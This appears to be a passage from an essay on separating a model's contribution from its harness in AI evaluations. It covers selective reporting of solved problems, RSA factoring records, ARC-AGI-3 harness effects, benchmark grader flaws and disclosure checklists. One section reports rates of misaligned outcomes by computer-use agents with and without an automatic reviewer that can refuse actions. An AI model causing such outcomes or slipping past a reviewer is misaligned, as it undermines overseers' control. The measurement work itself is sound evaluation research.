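DeepMind could measure the model's part in the Cohen–Lenstra proof by giving an earlier Gemini the same guidance, or by running Gemini 4 without Pagano. If Pagano suggested the main approach, the earlier Gemini might succeed with the guidance while Gemini 4 might fail without him. For 3SUM, the obvious test is to give the new model and an earlier Claude model the same cryptography task many times.

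### Problems attempted and problems announced

Alman and Vassilevska Williams report how many tokens the successful session used, but not how many other open problems the employee tried or how many sessions failed. If 500 similar sessions had failed, the discovery would have taken about 8 billion tokens in total, and the model would look much less reliable.

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao on the general difficulty: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem will solve about one if its users try 100 problems, and about ten if they try 1,000. A popular new release can therefore produce many announcements just because more people try it on more problems.

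Selective reporting can also make a new model look better than an old one that is equally good. Suppose each model has an independent 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems. On average, the new model will solve 16 problems that the old one failed, and the old one will solve 16 that the new one failed. A company that announces only the new model's 16 can truthfully say that the new model solved problems the old one failed.

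OpenAI disclosed more than most. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI says it tried all six of the prize problems that were still open. The effort took about 300 billion output tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Calling the result one success in six would be too harsh, because OpenAI took agents off the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

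Fixing the list in advance avoids the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier project that ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in one Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. That rate still depends on which problems are on the list. Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, says that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He chose the 68 conjectures from those that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them.

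### Two RSA records in 16 days

Factoring records let us calculate effort much more exactly. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers test themselves on a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both factors, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

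The best known method for such numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. For a large number $N$, its cost grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

The formula omits some factors that change slowly, so it is better for comparing numbers of similar size than for predicting a running time:

| Size of number | Exponent in the formula | Cost relative to 829 bits |
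|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.84 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 55.79 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 56.74 | 6.7 |

Each record was therefore about 2.6 times as hard as the one before. Using more machines can produce a gain of that size without any improvement in the model.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the 896-bit computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) adds that it ran on up to 2,048 GPUs, at low priority, in gaps between other jobs. Running all of them for ten days would have used 56 GPU-years, so on average just over half were working on it. By the formula, the same set-up could have factored Lu's 862-bit number in roughly four days, using about 12 GPU-years.

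Claude adapted CADO-NFS, an existing open-source program, to run on GPUs and managed the jobs. According to the technews account, this did not meaningfully speed up the sieve itself. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* likewise classifies the 2026 records as faster engineering, not a mathematical breakthrough. The work was useful and may have saved an expert weeks. But the size of the number factored doesn't measure Claude's contribution, because once a GPU version works, the next record depends mainly on how many GPUs are available.

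The two records therefore don't show that Claude is better than whatever model Devin was using. Weis had a large company's idle machines, and the ten-day computation must have begun around 9 September, after Lu had announced his result. Lu might have reached 896 bits first with 2.6 times as much GPU time. Devin is also an agent, and its name doesn't identify the model it runs on. To compare the models, a tester could give each one the original CADO-NFS code, the same harness and the same few GPUs, then measure how quickly each finished version factors the same smaller number. Including an earlier Claude would show whether the port needed the new model.

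## What should a claim about a new model report?

A claim about a new model should name the comparison behind it, and the best comparison depends on the reader's decision. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, are a good example. The benchmark's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. Both numbers are correct, but they suit different readers:

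| Reader | Harness | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster tracking models over time | One shared harness that stays the same | The same range for every generation |
| Evaluator judging danger | The best one found for each model, with equal tuning | Large enough for the curve to level off |
| Buyer | The one the buyer will use | What the buyer will spend |

Forecasters should use the 62.7%, because ARC Prize tests every company's models in the standard harness. If a shared harness has to change, the testers can run several models in both versions so forecasters can compare scores from before and after the change.

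An evaluator judging danger should pay more attention to the 99.9% figure, since someone intending harm would use whatever harness works. Evaluators should also retest old models, because a new harness can raise their scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older model than Astra, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

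Buyers need results for the product they will get, including its safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same network, but R&D World (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. According to Digital Applied (2026), safety filters stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of its trials and handed the work to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers had to choose between a "pure" test of Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and the older model's answers.

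### The case against separating model and harness

Some people would object that only the last of these readers is asking a sensible question. Nobody uses a network without a harness, and developers increasingly build the two together. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discards the hidden reasoning that Astra would normally keep. Few customers would choose that restriction. On this view, testers should compare finished systems and stop asking what the model contributed.

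People do replace a model or its harness separately, which supports the earlier reply from Zhang and colleagues that anyone comparing models still has to isolate the model. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Cognition put the model into the harness of its own agent, Devin. Cognition needed to know how Astra compared with other models in Devin, which a score from OpenAI's adapter couldn't show. Nvidia instead put a new harness around an existing model.

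The model's effect depends on the harness, so evaluators should measure it in the harnesses that people use.

### The runs to make, in order

1. **Run the old model in the new harness.** Subtracting its score from the new model's gives the new model's advantage in the harness that customers will now get. This run comes first because the old model may soon be withdrawn.
2. **Run the new model in the old harness.** This completes the crossed design and shows how much of the gain requires both changes. It also tells firms with older harnesses what they would gain by upgrading only the model.
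3. **Fix the tasks, graders and machines.** Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping the task order, interface settings and stopping rules the same in every cell. If a grader turns out to be wrong, the testers should regrade every model.
4. **Plot success against budget.** The plot should use tokens or money actually spent, because the name of an effort setting can mislead. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra cost $26,098 to test at maximum effort and $49,791 with reasoning turned off.
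5. **Repeat the runs.** The report should give the spread as well as the average.
6. **Publish the failures and the human help.** This includes abandoned targets, discarded runs, hints, and the hours people spent choosing tasks and checking results.

The budget curve has to cover both harnesses. Across the six effort settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. Someone who tested only in the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters.

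If success rates are near 50% and attempts are independent, about 385 attempts in each of the four cells are enough to estimate the model's average effect with a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. Estimating the interaction with the same margin takes about 1,540 attempts per cell. Many of these attempts should be on different tasks, since repeating one task doesn't show how the models do on others.

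### Machines can change the score

The computer that runs the agent's programs can affect the result even when the model, harness and tasks are the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest level, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory.

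Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but scores hardly changed, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing large software packages. Under tight limits, these models ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed.

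The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which the system stops the task. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. That threshold is reasonable for coding agents, though a test with few tasks needs a wider margin.

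Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its resources using Anthropic's method and allows eight hours for every task. The benchmark's version numbers now indicate how to treat old results. A change in the first number requires rerunning the models, a change in the second requires only regrading the saved answers, and a change in the third leaves the old scores valid. Under this rule, the CORE-Bench corrections described earlier would have applied to Opus 4.1 as well as Opus 4.5.

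### Harnesses that hide the model

A shared harness can also make different models look identical by handling the difficult parts of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. The benchmark's harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

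Separately, the grader checked the form of the submission but not whether the records were true, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones.

To separate the two faults, the researchers ran seven models in two harnesses and graded every submission in two ways. They used one task, with five runs per model in each harness:

| | Original grader | Grader that checks the records |
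|---|---|---|
| Harness does the work | All seven score 0.987 | All seven score 1.000 |
| Model does the work | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Correcting only the grader revealed no differences between the seven models, because they had all submitted the same data. Changing only the harness produced differences, but the grades were unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B received 0.523 without submitting any correct records, while GPT-5 received 0.768 for perfect data.

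Giving the model more of the work doesn't necessarily make a test better. GPT-4o-mini scored zero because it never submitted anything, so its score may be weak evidence of how it handles faulty data. The four strongest models also tied at 1.000 on this task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues suggest either giving the model the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test or presenting the score as a result for the whole system. Running the harness with a simple script in place of the model is an easy way to check whether either remedy is needed.

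Their longer test, with 50 runs per model on five tasks, also shows why averages aren't enough. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. A firm that can't check every result might well prefer Haiku.

### When only two or three runs are affordable

A tester who can run only two combinations of model and harness should run the old and new models in the harness that matters to the reader. This measures the model's effect in that harness but not in others. If a company has already made the usual launch comparison, of its old model in its old harness with its new model in its new harness, the best third run is the old model in the new harness.

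ARC-AGI-3 lacks exactly that run. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% in the standard harness, but neither ARC Prize's post nor OpenAI's launch post gives its score in the adapter:

| | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra, the new model, adds 54.9 points in the standard harness, and giving Astra the adapter adds another 37.2. If the adapter doesn't lower Sol's score, and Sol does no better with it than Astra does, the model's Shapley share could be anywhere from 27 to 74 of the 92 points. Nvidia's result with Opus 5 shows that an older model can sometimes do extremely well in a better harness.

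A small sample would narrow this range considerably. On a benchmark with many tasks, running the missing cell on 50 chosen at random would estimate its score to within about 14 points. The Shapley share would then be known to within about 7 points, assuming the other three scores are accurate.

When nobody has tested the other combinations of model and harness, the claim should describe the whole system. An example is "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a simpler harness. The gain comes from the model and the harness together." Similarly, "Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Mozilla's new pipeline" is accurate, but "Mythos Preview is 12 times better than Opus 4.6 at finding bugs" would need a test of both models in the same pipeline, which Mozilla hasn't published.

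### The harness card

Readers can judge whether two set-ups match only if the testers describe them. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a harness card covering seven layers of the software. The examples here come from the most elaborate harness in their own experiment:

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
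| Tools | Tools available, their descriptions, format of errors | Only tools relevant to the task; structured error messages |
| Context | Length limit, summarising, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; five relevant steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping, delegation, going back | Three tries; return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Logs that let others audit a failure | Full record of each run; ten saved states |
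| Verification | Checks on outputs and answers | Self-check at each step; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve | List of permitted tools |

The card doesn't require everyone to use the same harness, and a company can fill it in without publishing its code. For the comparisons discussed here, it also needs to list the tokens and money spent, the number of runs, the coverage, and how much tuning each model received. Zhang and colleagues' card for their own harness also leaves out how they chose its settings.

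They recommend reporting a statistic for the interaction as well, partial eta-squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squared differences, and the error term measures how much repeated runs disagree. The statistic is easy to misread because a high value doesn't necessarily mean a large interaction. In the paper's own results, it is about 0.92 because the repeated runs were nearly identical, although the interaction accounts for only 9% of the variation in average scores. Reporting the interaction in percentage points, with a margin of error, would be clearer.

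### How often papers describe their tests

Academic papers rarely provide anything close to a harness card. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models and obtained the full text of 4,766. The share that disclosed each setting, among papers where it applied, was:

| Setting | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
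| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable configuration setting | 1.18% |

The last figure is strict, since a single omission counts as a failure, and researchers who gave the model no tools may have seen no reason to mention them. A language model also extracted the data, and about half of the full texts are medical papers. But these problems are unlikely to explain such low figures for tools and reasoning. The share of papers with complete descriptions is rising slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

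The audit proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether the model used reasoning. Most papers could report these in about two sentences. Doing so would be an improvement, but the core items aren't enough for comparing two agents because they omit the harness and the budget.

The audit also shows how few comparisons isolate a single change. In its illustration, a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified falls to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools or using a simpler harness. Only three steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and all three also change the model.

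### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish at launch

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol beside Astra on most tests. Each score is the model's highest at any effort setting, so the two models may have run at different settings. The post compares Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8% and discloses only in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness.

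The post also mixes two causes when it says that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as "the current GPT‑5.6 Sol experience". At the same time, OpenAI was updating the Codex harness to make it faster. Timing Sol in the updated Codex would show how much of the improvement came from Astra.

But one of OpenAI's safety tests has all four cells. It measures how often an agent using a computer causes misaligned outcomes, with and without an automatic reviewer that can refuse the agent's actions:

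| | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Switching to Astra lowers the rate by 19.6 points without the reviewer but by only 2.5 points with it. Switching models or adding the reviewer achieves most of the improvement on its own, so a company that already uses the reviewer has much less to gain from the new model. The combined fall from 22.0% to 1.8% doesn't show this.

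Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 averages most scores over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied. The card takes competitors' scores from their own documents without rerunning the tests. R&D World reports that the card updates the scores for Opus 4.8 and notes changes to the harness, which suggests that Anthropic reran at least some tests of its older model. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5's 83.4% in Codex, but Anthropic itself advises scepticism about leads that small.

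OpenAI reran Claude models on some tests, including a medical one. This is valuable because scores can vary between testers. On Terminal-Bench Science, Vellum gives Fable 5's score in Anthropic's set-up as 24.7%, while OpenAI's table lists 21.4%. The standard error is about 4 points, so this difference could easily be chance.

The companies also handled corrections differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a public list of changes, one of which corrects the effort setting behind a score. OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, according to a Fortune investigation that The Next Web describes. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A researcher at Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

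### Cost, retired models, secrecy and incentives

The extra runs can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues made 1,800 attempts at coding tasks for $216, and at the same cost per attempt, a test of two models in two harnesses would cost about $96. Long tasks cost far more, but the missing run may still be a small part of the total. ARC Prize's 12 published runs of Astra cost about $359,000 altogether. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, so one run of Sol in the adapter would probably have added only a few per cent.

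Retired models are harder to compare because testers can no longer run them in a new harness. Companies can avoid this problem by running the old model in the new harness before withdrawing it, or by keeping it available to outside testers. Testers can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, as a fixed reference. If its score rises by 8 points when the harness changes, the new harness is better for that model, though it may not help other models equally.

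A company may have good reasons to keep a harness secret, such as protecting a product or withholding a tool for attacking software, but it can still publish a harness card and let an outside tester run the crossed design under a confidentiality agreement. Restricting access to the model is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could evaluate only Fable 5.

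Commercial incentives may be the hardest problem, because a company gains little by showing that its old model does almost as well in the new harness. Benchmark organisers can more easily insist on this comparison. Epoch AI already reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent software, and ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both the standard harness and the developer's own. If organisers also required the previous model's score in the developer's harness, readers could compare both models in both harnesses.
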